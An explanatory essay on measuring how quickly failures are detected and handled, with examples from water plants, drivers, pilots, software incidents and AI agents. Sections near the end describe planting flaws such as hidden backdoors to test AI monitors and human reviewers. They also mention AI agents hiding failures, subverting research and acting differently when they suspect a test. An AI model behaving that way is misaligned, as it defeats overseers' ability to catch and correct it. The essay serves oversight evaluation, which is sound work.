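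Engineers who choose the situations at their desks may leave out something important. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting an eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only in the field. The report recommends observing and interviewing people at work first. At the water plant, this might reveal that the night operator also answers the emergency phone, in which case the simulator should include emergency calls.

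The situations should also include some in which the machine is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' scale, even if the display also showed data that contradicted the prediction. The experiment measured judgments rather than times, but a timing test that used only correct alarms could also be misleading, because it would not show how people perform when the machine is wrong.

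The rule for what counts as a response affects the measured time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report that researchers usually count a driver as having taken over when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. Other researchers require 10 degrees of steering, which would give a longer time for a driver who turns the wheel gradually.

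Even randomly timed failures can be partly predictable. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver took over nine times, and each request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. After 50 seconds without a request, a driver who had noticed the pattern would know that one was coming within 10 seconds. Giving each minute of a long session the same small chance of a failure avoids this, because the time already spent waiting gives no clue. Some sessions should have no failure, which also lets engineers count how often people intervene needlessly.

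Suppose 20 operators face a simulated overdose, 17 stop the pump within 10 minutes of the alarm, and 3 haven't stopped it when the trial ends after 30 minutes. Those 3 are censored observations, but they still count as too late. Leaving them out would give a success rate of 100% instead of 85%.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have run many such tests on drivers of automated cars. Take-over time is usually the time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes or steers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

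The longest average time came from a study in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In general, drivers took longer when they had more time. The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Change in the test | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
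| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Some warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Warning that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, although older people generally have slower reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that take-over time depends largely on how urgent the driver thinks the situation is, rather than on how fast the driver can move. A simulator therefore has to reproduce the real time limit. Operators who believed they had an hour to stop the pump might take longer than those who knew they had 10 minutes.

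Mean take-over times also give little information about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues converted medians to means by multiplying them by 1.123, a mean-to-median ratio taken from the 14 studies that reported both. If take-over times follow a lognormal distribution, this ratio corresponds to a σ of about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 1 driver in 20 would then need more than 5.3 seconds and 1 in 100 more than 7.4. These estimates are rough because they treat very different studies as one, and they leave out drivers who never responded, as the reported means did.

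Take-over times can vary much more when the situation is not urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which noncritical take-overs took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution instead of a single summary figure.

### A test with silent failures

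Unlike most of these studies, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested drivers who received no warning. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked by itself. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers had a display that outlined the objects the car had detected, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. Half drove in simulated daylight and half at night.

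The drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events the researchers analyzed, or about 15%. They were less likely to take over in time at night or when something hid the hazard at first. The displays had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over, though drivers who reported being more aware of the situation did better.

The researchers measured how long before the collision each driver acted, which is similar to the margin defined for the water plant. This time averaged 1.1 seconds, although the first sign of the hazard was visible roughly 10 seconds before the collision. The average was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day.

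The 85% success rate probably overstates how many crashes the drivers would have prevented. As soon as a driver braked or steered enough to count as taking over, the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event, as if the driver had avoided the hazard. But a driver who brakes half a second before reaching a pedestrian will usually still hit them. To count prevented crashes, the experimenters would have to keep the simulator running until the car had stopped or passed the hazard. Likewise, the water plant trial should continue after the operator reaches for the controls, until the pump stops.

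### Why simulator times may be too short

People in a test usually expect something to go wrong. The drivers in the silent-failure study had practiced with one such failure beforehand. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, told their 24 drivers that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions. The automation then steered toward a motorcycle in all eight automated trials. This suited their study of how much control drivers felt they had, but response times from such a test would be little help in predicting how quickly a driver would respond after months without a failure.

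Test sessions are also short. Each trial by George and colleagues lasted less than two minutes, and the trials added up to about 14 minutes of driving. That is well short of Bainbridge's half hour, so the drivers' attention had little time to fade. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, researchers varied the length of each trial between 3 and 5 minutes to stop drivers from anticipating the request, but a driver still had only a few minutes to become bored.

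Finally, nothing is at stake in a simulator, which can make people respond faster or slower than they would in real operation. An operator in a simulator can stop the pump at the first doubt because no town will lose its chlorine, but might spend a few minutes at the real plant checking whether the alarm is false. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who feel no danger have less reason to hurry.

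Response times measured in simulators can be longer than those measured in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's mostly simulator-based studies. The situations and drivers differed, and the manufacturers' drivers may well have been trained to take over, so the comparison can't show how the simulator itself affects response times. It does show that engineers shouldn't simply add a standard correction to a simulator result.

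Experiments that compare expected with unexpected failures give better evidence about surprise. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. When the event surprised them, the pilots responded more slowly and made more mistakes in the procedures.

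Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, had 20 airline pilots practice in predictable scenarios and then recover from a stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recommended recovery steps when the stall surprised them. A test should therefore record whether each action was correct as well as when it happened, since a fast response can be wrong.

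A modest error in the measured time can matter. With a median handling time of 8 minutes and a σ of 0.6, 25% of the water plant's overdoses would exceed the 12-minute limit. If operators in the simulator were a minute faster because they expected the alarm, the measured median would be 7 minutes and the estimate would fall to 18%. The plant would expect about 10 overruns a year but have 13.

The best remedy is to surprise each person once and treat that response as the main result. Later trials can show how people improve with practice. But surprise is hard to arrange. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* expected difficulty in surprising enough pilots, even with events chosen because they were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain. It helps to hide the purpose of the session, for example by presenting it as a test of a new screen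 layout and explaining the real purpose afterward.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the plant wants to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators respond in time. If exactly 95% did, the chance that *n* randomly chosen operators would all succeed is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So if 59 out of 59 succeed, the plant can rule out a success rate below 95% with 95% confidence. To show a 99% success rate it needs 299 successes in a row, and for 99.9% it needs 2,995.

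A test can also allow a few misses if it includes more trials.

| Misses allowed | Trials to show 95% | Trials to show 99% | Chance that operators with a true rate of 99% pass the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The last column shows that operators who respond in time 99% of the time would still fail the 59-trial test almost half the time, because it allows no misses. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good system, so the shortest test isn't always the cheapest.

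The plant has to choose a row before it starts the trials. If it plans 59 trials but extends them to 93 after one miss, a group with a true success rate of 95% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. Extending the trials after every miss would raise the chance further.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated tests of the same few people are not. In an extreme case, 5% of operators would always respond too late and the rest always in time. Six operators with ten trials each would provide 60 trials, but there would be a 74% chance that the six included no late responders and every response was in time. A small plant could join with others that use the same control-room design to find 59 operators. Otherwise it can test its own operators several times over a year, but the result will apply only to them.

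Running more trials does not correct for unrealistic conditions. If 59 operators who expect an alarm all stop the pump in time, the result applies only to operators who expect an alarm. It also applies only to the system they used. The National Academies recommend testing with users again before each software update, particularly one that changes what users see or how the system behaves.

### Planting failures in live work

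Planted failures avoid some of the problems of simulators because people encounter them during a normal shift. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners are checking, and measures how often the screeners spot the weapons. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients, and face sanctions if they refuse.

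A test can hide the right answer from people who still know they are being tested. A technician who can tell which sample came from the tester may handle it with extra care, and the result then measures how well the laboratory can perform rather than how well it usually does. The X-ray test hides both the answer and the fact that it is a test, at least until the screener responds.

The water plant could test an operator much as the X-ray test does, without overdosing real water. Engineers would send a false high reading to the alarm and the operator's screen while the controller kept using the real one. When the operator pressed the stop button, the software would record the time and, before the pump stopped, tell the operator it was a test. If the real chlorine level rose during the test, the real alarm would have to take over at once.

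This would measure the 6 minutes from the alarm to the stopped pump in the illustrative overdose, but not the 2 minutes before the alarm. Engineers could measure those by running a prepared sample of overdosed water past the sensor. They would also have to make sure that no false readings remained in the system afterward, to avoid a mistake like the one at Knight Capital, where a trading desk used leftover test data.

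### Seeding flaws into AI agents' work

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to use planted failures to test their oversight of internal AI agents. A company would insert flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' work and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It would test the two together because a flaw can be missed at any stage. For example, if monitors flagged 90% of flaws, an automatic filter passed half of those on to reviewers, and the reviewers recognized 75% of the ones they saw, the company would catch only 34% of the flaws, while a test of the monitors alone would show 90%.

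Apollo Research has inserted failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Such a test may need many planted flaws. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, of which people review about 50. If staff picked those 50 at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The real chance is presumably higher for serious flaws, because automated filtering selects what people see. Adding a second set of flaws after the filter, and reporting the two results separately, would be a more practical way to measure the reviewers' own performance.

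The company also has to keep the planted flaws from doing harm. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of each flaw's location and when it was planted, and software should block the changes containing those flaws from entering the company's products even if every reviewer approves them.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how many real flaws a company would catch, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting flaws can also change how reviewers usually perform, since finding something every week gives them a reason to keep looking, and they may stop paying attention after a year of finding nothing. This is a reason to plant flaws continually instead of once a year, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the planting continues.

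### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws also allow an estimate of how many natural flaws the reviewers missed. Suppose a company plants 40 flaws, and its reviewers catch 30 of them along with 60 natural ones. They caught 75% of the planted flaws. If they also caught 75% of the natural ones, then

natural flaws ≈ 60 / 0.75 = 80,

so they missed about 20.

Planting only 40 flaws gives an imprecise estimate. A measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 86%, so there could be 70 to 100 natural flaws, of which 10 to 40 were missed. Planting 160 flaws would roughly halve the uncertainty in the rate.

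The estimate also assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted flaws were obvious and 20 were subtle, and the reviewers caught all the obvious ones but only 10 of the subtle ones. Suppose also that 10 of the 60 natural flaws they found were obvious and 50 were subtle. There would then be about 10 obvious natural flaws and 100 subtle ones, so the reviewers would have missed about 50 natural flaws instead of the 20 estimated from the totals alone.

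Sorting flaws by difficulty helps only if the planted ones cover the whole range of difficulty. People tend to plant flaws they can imagine, and an AI agent trying to hide its actions might produce flaws they can't. The estimate of 20 missed flaws is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Companies can improve the estimate by planting copies of flaws that reviewers overlooked in the past.

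Each planted flaw also has a known start time, so the company can measure how long the reviewers took to find it. If they caught 30 of the 40 flaws but only 18 within a day, the catch rate is 75% overall but 45% for a one-day limit.

### When the human label is late

When a failure was not planted, a person dating its onset from a recording may notice it late, which makes every time measured from the onset they chose too short.

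*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. The monitor predicts the next frame of the robot's video, and large prediction errors indicate that something differs from what the monitor learned in training. It classifies each attempt as a success, a known failure (for example, something blocking the needle) or an unfamiliar problem such as glare. The best version classified about 91% of the test videos correctly.

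To measure the monitor's speed, the researchers compared it with a human observer and treated the observer's time as the true time of failure. On average, the monitor reported failures 1 to 3 seconds before the observer did, in videos about 10 seconds long. If the observer's times were correct, the monitor would have detected failures before they began, but a detection time can't be negative. Most likely, the failures were already visible in the images before the observer recognized them, although the monitor may sometimes have predicted a failure that had not yet started.

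But an early reaction doesn't prove that a failure has begun. Another version of the monitor reacted about 6 to 9 seconds before the observer, near the start of many of the videos. Ho and colleagues suspect that this version fit its calibration data too closely and would give more false alarms. Anyone who moves the onset earlier because of a monitor's reaction should first check how often the monitor reacts when nothing goes wrong.

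A person can produce a better label by going through the recording frame by frame, applying a written rule such as "the needle is no longer fully visible" without seeing the monitor's answer. Two people can do this separately and compare their times. Covering the gauge on purpose at a recorded moment would be better still. Even then, engineers should log both when they inject the fault and when the failure appears, because the fault may have no effect at first.

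An error of 3 seconds hardly matters at the water plant, where the time limit is 12 minutes, but in the silent-failure driving study it would be nearly three times the average margin.

Times measured on recordings can also leave out delays that occur in live use. When Ho and colleagues ran their monitor with a real robot, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the video had to travel over a network to another computer. With that delay, a monitor that was a few seconds faster than the human observer on recorded video would have been minutes slower than the same observer on site.

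## Estimating the times from field records

Unlike tests with planted failures, records of real operation also cover failures that engineers did not think of, but people mostly keep these records for purposes other than timing. At the water plant, the alarm log would record the alarm at minute 2, and the pump's log would record the stop at minute 8. Neither log would show that the operator noticed the alarm at minute 4 unless the operator acknowledged it by pressing a button.

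| Record | What it usually contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder | Instrument readings and control inputs, often several a second | What the pilots understood, except where the voice recording reveals it |
| Alarm log | When each alarm sounded and when someone acknowledged it | Failures that set off no alarm |
| Incident ticket | When staff opened and closed it | The onset, which somebody has to work out later |
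| AI agent's transcript | The agent's actions and the replies it received | Later effects on other systems |
| Public incident database | Published cases from many organizations | Cases that nobody published, and often a start or end time |

One such database is the VOID, which collects public reports of software incidents. In March 2022 it held 1,856 reports from 610 organizations, and the reports ranged from social media posts to full investigations (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). The VOID's staff enter a duration only when the report states one or gives enough information to calculate it.

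Staff may close a ticket days after service is restored, or close it because nobody has complained lately, so the closing time doesn't reliably show when, or whether, service was restored. An analyst should check a sample of tickets against the system's logs before trusting the rest.

### Failures that are still open

Suppose a company has tickets for ten failures. Staff closed six of them after 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 40 hours. The other four are censored observations because they were still open when the analyst copied the records, having been open for 10, 20, 50 and 50 hours.

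The closed cases alone have a median of 6.5 hours. Treating the open cases as if they had closed when the records stopped gives 11.5 hours, which is still too short. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients' survival times, gives 13 hours. It works like this:

1. Sort all ten times, and mark which cases are still open.
2. At each time when a failure closed, count the failures known to have lasted at least that long.
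3. Work out the fraction of those that stayed open.
4. Multiply the share still open so far by that fraction.
5. When the record of an open case ends, leave the share unchanged but drop the case from later counts.
6. Take the first time at which the share falls to 50% or less as the median.

| Hours | Failures counted | Event | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One closes | 9/10 = 90% |
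| 3 | 9 | One closes | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 5 | 8 | One closes | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 8 | 7 | One closes | 70% × 6/7 = 60% |
| 10 | 6 | One record ends | 60% |
| 13 | 5 | One closes | 60% × 4/5 = 48% |
| 20 | 4 | One record ends | 48% |
| 40 | 3 | One closes | 48% × 2/3 = 32% |
| 50 | 2 | Two records end | 32% |

The failure last seen at 10 hours counts in the first four rows because it was certainly open at those times, but not at 13 hours, when nobody knows whether it was still open.

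The same table gives the share of failures closed within any limit up to 50 hours. For a 24-hour limit, the estimate is 52%, while the closed cases alone would give 5 out of 6, or 83%. The table can't give the mean, since 32% of failures last longer than 50 hours and nobody knows how much longer.

With only ten cases, the estimate is also imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the median of about 5 hours to more than 50, so a report that gives the 13-hour median should also give this range.

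The method assumes that a record's ending is unrelated to how much longer the failure will last. This is reasonable if the records end because the analyst copied them on a certain day. It fails if staff moved the 10-hour case to another team because it was too hard for them. Hard cases probably take longer, so the estimate would be too short. The analyst should follow such cases into the other team's records.

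### When a few incidents last very long

Most software incidents are short and a few are extremely long. InfoQ reports that 53% of the incidents in the VOID ended within two hours. In a later talk published by IT Revolution, Nash shows the same pattern at one company after another, based on almost 10,000 incidents.

Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) used Cloudflare's public status records. The four longest incidents lasted 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. In a set of 1,000 incidents, the longest one alone would add more than 5 hours to the average. All four concerned billing, so the author excluded every billing incident. That makes sense for studying the network's reliability, but a customer with a billing problem would want those incidents included. Anyone who excludes cases should say which ones and why.

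A mean can be hard to estimate even from a clean record. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) compares two imaginary services. Incident lengths at the first cluster around a mean of 15 minutes, while at the second, one minute is the most common length and longer incidents become steadily rarer but never negligible. If the second service also has a mean of 15 minutes, nearly three-quarters of that mean comes from incidents longer than 1,000 minutes, which make up about 1 in 2,200 incidents. A team with 350 incidents would most likely have had none of these, and its average would then be about 4 minutes instead of 15.

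Real data may be less extreme. *Measuring Incident Duration* uses a lognormal distribution based on one company's figures, with a median of 70 minutes and 5% of incidents longer than 9 hours. The distribution's mean is 153 minutes, which is longer than almost three-quarters of the incidents, and the longest 5% account for about 35% of the total time.

### How often the mean changes by chance

*Incident Metrics in SRE*, by Štěpán Davidovič and published by Google in 2021, examines whether mean time to recovery can show that a team has improved. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running. Davidovič used data from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents.

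Each simulation drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the means. The groups had roughly 50 to 300 incidents each. The improvement was real in every run, but the mean often failed to show it. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the mean got worse | Runs in which it improved by at least 15 minutes |
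|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

We can also use these figures to work out how often the mean appears to change when nothing has improved. For the mean to get worse despite a 10% cut, the unshortened group's mean must have been at least 10% lower by chance before the cut. Both groups came from the same incidents, so either was equally likely to have the lower mean. If Company A changed nothing, its mean would therefore still appear to fall by 10% or more in about 38% of comparisons. For Companies B and C the figures are 40% and 20%. A rise of similar size is just as likely, so at the two smaller companies, A and B, chance alone would usually move the mean by 10% or more.

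The median and the 95th percentile didn't work well either, according to *Measuring Incident Duration*. Davidovič allowed exceptions for very large datasets, such as records of hard disk failures, and for very large improvements, such as an 80% cut.

*Measuring Incident Duration* argues against giving up on durations altogether. It repeated the simulation with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives less weight to the longest ones. A run counted as a success if the improvement was statistically significant.

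| Real cut in duration | Incidents in each group | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before the change and 40 after it to detect a 10% cut reliably. It could detect a 50% cut in two years.

The water plant's handling times vary less, with a σ of 0.6 compared with 1.25 in this simulation. Even so, a 95% chance of detecting a drop in the median from 8 minutes to 7 would require records of about 525 overdoses before the change and as many after it. At one overdose a week, that is about ten years of records for each period. Detecting a drop to 4 minutes would require about 20 overdoses in each period, or less than five months of records.

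### What to report instead

The most useful figure is usually the share of failures that staff contained within the time limit, reported with the number of cases and an allowance for those still open. Unlike the geometric mean, it relates the record to harm. If a team halved its typical handling time while its worst cases got longer, the geometric mean would still improve.

This share also varies by chance. If 25% of the water plant's overdoses exceed the limit, there will be 13 overruns a year on average, but anything from 7 to 19 would be unsurprising. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular change worked should time the stage it was meant to shorten. For example, a new sensor should shorten the 2 minutes before the alarm, and that time doesn't depend on how long the operator takes to diagnose the problem.

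Long cases need individual study. Nash recommends favoring detailed accounts of incidents over summary figures, and studying near misses too. At the water plant, an overdose that the operator stopped at minute 11 did no harm, but it may have the same causes as one stopped at minute 13.

Teams can also report who or what found each failure. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of detecting more than 80% of serious incidents internally before the first customer report. To count, an incident needs a linked alert that went off by the time staff created the incident. The rule excludes alerts that staff connect to an incident only afterward, but it doesn't check whether a customer reported the problem first. If a customer complained at 9:00, an alert went off at 9:10 and staff created the incident at 9:15, GitLab would count the incident as internally detected.

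None of these times measures harm by itself. Verica, the company behind the VOID, found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how bad it was. Within one type of failure, each extra minute may still add harm. Mixing types can hide this effect, because ten minutes without emergency calls can do more harm than a day without a photo-sharing service. The record should therefore include the type of failure and its harm per minute as well as its duration.

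### Pilots' responses in investigation reports

Aviation failures are among the best investigated in any field. In a master's thesis at MIT, Perez Gago (2025) analyzed final investigation reports from authorities around the world on airliner system failures from 2000 to 2024. Perez Gago assessed whether the pilots responded appropriately and compared the results across aircraft systems and generations, and with those of a similar study of the 1990s. MIT also issued the study as a report, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago and Hansman, 2026).

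The share of appropriate responses was higher in newer generations of aircraft. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved since the earlier study. But responses to failures of the instruments, navigation systems and automatic flight system were poor in both periods, and responses to fuel system failures were poor in the later one.

Alert messages in the cockpit help explain the difference. Pilots were more likely to respond well to a hydraulic or electrical failure when a message was their first sign of it. Messages had no substantial effect for failures involving instruments, fuel or automatic flight. Perez Gago used a theory that divides awareness of a situation into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Pilots had trouble with understanding and predicting when the signs were late or subtle, or when one failure affected systems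 that seemed unrelated to it.

A faster alert would shorten the detection time in all these cases, but for complex systems it might not shorten the handling time much. A specification for such a system needs a limit on diagnosis time as well as detection time.

These shares don't show how often pilots respond well in general, because investigators rarely write a final report on a failure that the crew handled without trouble. Suppose crews responded well to 980 failures and badly to 20. If investigators reported on all 20 bad responses but only 30 of the good ones, the reports would show 60% appropriate responses instead of 98%. The comparisons between systems are more reliable, but only if investigators choose cases in much the same way for each system.

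Other records include more of the ordinary cases. Airlines, for example, collect data from routine flights, which could provide response times for failures that never led to an investigation.

### Detection times for AI failures

Published detection times for AI failures are scarce. Bajaj's collection includes 36 public incidents and 14 invented ones based on patterns at companies. Of the public incidents, 19 were silent, meaning no alert revealed them.

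| Type of failure | Public cases | Invented cases | Silent share of public cases | Median detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 3 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 3 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 0 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation | 5 | 0 | 100% | 720 hours |

In an evaluation failure, the tests or monitors themselves have gone wrong. Bajaj defines this type as silent, so its 100% silent rate follows from the definition. Of the 31 incidents of other types, 14 (45%) were silent.

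The order of the medians is plausible, because an overloaded server produces errors that ordinary alarms detect, while a misleading test score looks like a good result. The numbers are much less certain. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, a silent share of 19 in 36 would be compatible with a true share of 37% to 68%. The sample isn't random, because courts, regulators and journalists mostly deal with serious cases. A median from four or five cases could also change a lot with one more case.

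Bajaj labeled all the incidents alone. A second engineer independently classified 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure every time, but didn't check the detection times or whether the incidents were silent.

Some of the figures also seem to include invented cases. In the public incidents column, Bajaj's table lists 71% of infrastructure failures as critical or high in severity. That percentage is impossible with the four real cases, but adding the three invented ones makes seven, and five of seven is 71%. It is unclear from the table whether the detection times include the invented cases too. The 720 hours can't be affected, because no evaluation failures were invented, but the 2 hours might be.

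Bajaj also defines "silent" inconsistently. In one place, Bajaj says people discover silent failures weeks to months later. Of the 13 safety and compliance failures, 8 are silent, so the median discovery time for that type would then have to be at least a couple of weeks, but it is three days. The labels apparently depend only on how someone found the failure.

In this small collection, people found broken servers within hours and broken tests after weeks. The median detection times for infrastructure and evaluation failures differ by a factor of 360, or about two and a half orders of magnitude, not the six that Bajaj reports.

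### How quickly companies review their agents

AI companies have better data on their own agents than any outsider can collect, but they publish little of it. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that its monitors check a whole conversation within about 30 minutes after it ends. Staff who receive an alert are expected to dismiss it as false or pause the agent within another 30 minutes.

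These figures can't be added to give a one-hour limit from onset. If an agent did something harmful in the first hour of a ten-hour session, a check after the session ended could come nine hours later. A 30-minute expectation is also not a measured time. In the incident that OpenAI's monitor flagged within 15 minutes, the run went on for hours.

Anthropic's statement that reviews almost always happen within a week is closer to a measurement, but it gives no percentage or number of cases. It also seems to cover only the small share of flagged transcripts that people review. Nobody can put the rest into a Kaplan-Meier table without knowing what happened to them. If they are waiting for a person, they are open cases, and the median time to review is unknown because most flags never get one. If an automated filter correctly dismissed them, they are closed. Pistillo and colleagues want companies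 to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve, with their own times, which would help to settle this.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a broader measure. Companies would randomly sample AI-written research output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and track the defects people later found in the samples. They would report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each severity level. They would also record what kind of human review each output had received and how much AI had helped with it.

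Random sampling has an advantage over incident databases, which don't record how much work went well. The proposal still has practical problems. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and much of the output is partly written by humans. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

Suppose people have found defects in 20 of 200 sampled code changes after six months. Most of the other 180 may have no defect to find, so they can't be treated as open cases like unfinished repairs. Counting them all as undiscovered defects would make detection look very poor, while ignoring them would assume that nobody had missed anything. The company could estimate the number missed by having experts thoroughly examine, say, 60 of the 180. If they found 3 more defects, there would be about 9 among the 180, and people would have found roughly 20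 of the 29.

### Failures that nobody found

The Kaplan-Meier method can't correct for failures that nobody has found, because they don't appear in the record, even as open cases. Bajaj points out that the detection time of a silent failure is infinite as long as the monitors stay the same and nobody notices the harm or audits the output.

Field records make detection of recent failures look faster than it is, because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose an AI company takes 90 days on average to find a failure, with most found sooner and a few much later (an exponential distribution). An analyst looks at failures that began 180 days ago and failures that began 30 days ago. People have found 86% of the older group, after an average of 62 days. They have found only 28% of the newer group, after an average of 14 days, because any failure that takes longer than 30 days to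 find is not in the records yet. Detection appears to have become about four times as fast, although the true average is still 90 days.

The analyst can avoid this error by allowing both groups the same amount of time for detection. If the analyst counts only the older failures that people found within 30 days, their average is also 14 days, and the apparent improvement disappears.

Better monitoring can also make the recorded average detection time worse. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year. Its alarms catch 60 of them after an hour. The other 40 are silent, and customers report 10 of those after 200 hours. If the company then starts regular audits that find all 40 silent failures after 100 hours, the recorded average rises from about 29 hours to about 41, because it now includes the 30 failures that previously went unrecorded.

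| | Before the audits | With the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by alarms | 60, after 1 hour | 60, after 1 hour |
| Silent failures found | 10, after 200 hours | 40, after 100 hours |
| Silent failures never found | 30 | 0 |
| Recorded mean detection time | 29 hours | 41 hours |

No failure took longer to find than before, and 40 were found sooner, but the recorded mean detection time rose by more than a third. A manager with a target for that mean would have a reason to cancel the audits.

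To avoid this, the company should report the alarm cases and the audit cases separately, with the number of each. A rise in audit cases should not count against the team until audits have been running long enough for a fair comparison. The company should also date each failure from its onset, not from the audit that found it.

Audits miss failures too, particularly those an AI agent hides on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the observed number of incidents in which AI systems subverted research could be far below the true number. Planted failures give a rough check on what the audits miss.

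## Comparing these measures with accuracy benchmarks for AI

We can use an AI system's score on an accuracy benchmark to estimate how often it will make mistakes on similar tasks, but not to predict when the mistakes will happen, whether anyone will notice them, how long they will last or how much damage they will do.

Accuracy benchmarks can give two wrong answers the same mark even though one is much easier to notice. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed benchmark runs by one team of AI agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. A benchmark marks this answer wrong like any other. A supervisor would easily have noticed the crash, but the software replaced it with what looked like a normal result.

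The choice of tasks can also hide slow detection. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five older models on 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models were almost perfect at recognizing that one sensor had passed its safety limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several sensors were high at once and each was still below its limit. These models would have had excellent scores on a benchmark with only single-sensor tasks, although they missed the cases where an early warning was possible.

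### Two controllers for the water plant

Suppose the water plant is choosing between two new controllers that each make a million dosing decisions a year, or about one every 32 seconds. Controller A starts an overdose 10 times a year and controller B 40 times. If each overdose counts as one wrong decision, A is right 99.999% of the time and B 99.996%. But B's screen makes it easier to see what has gone wrong, so its median handling time is 5 minutes, compared with 20 for A.

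As before, the water becomes unsafe 12 minutes after onset, each further minute costs $5,000, and handling times follow a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.6. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are right | 99.999% | 99.996% |
| Overdoses per year | 10 | 40 |
| Median handling time | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Overdoses that outlast the time limit | 80% | 7% |
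| Expected overrun per overdose | 12.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Expected cost per overdose | $63,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected cost per year | $630,000 | $60,000 |

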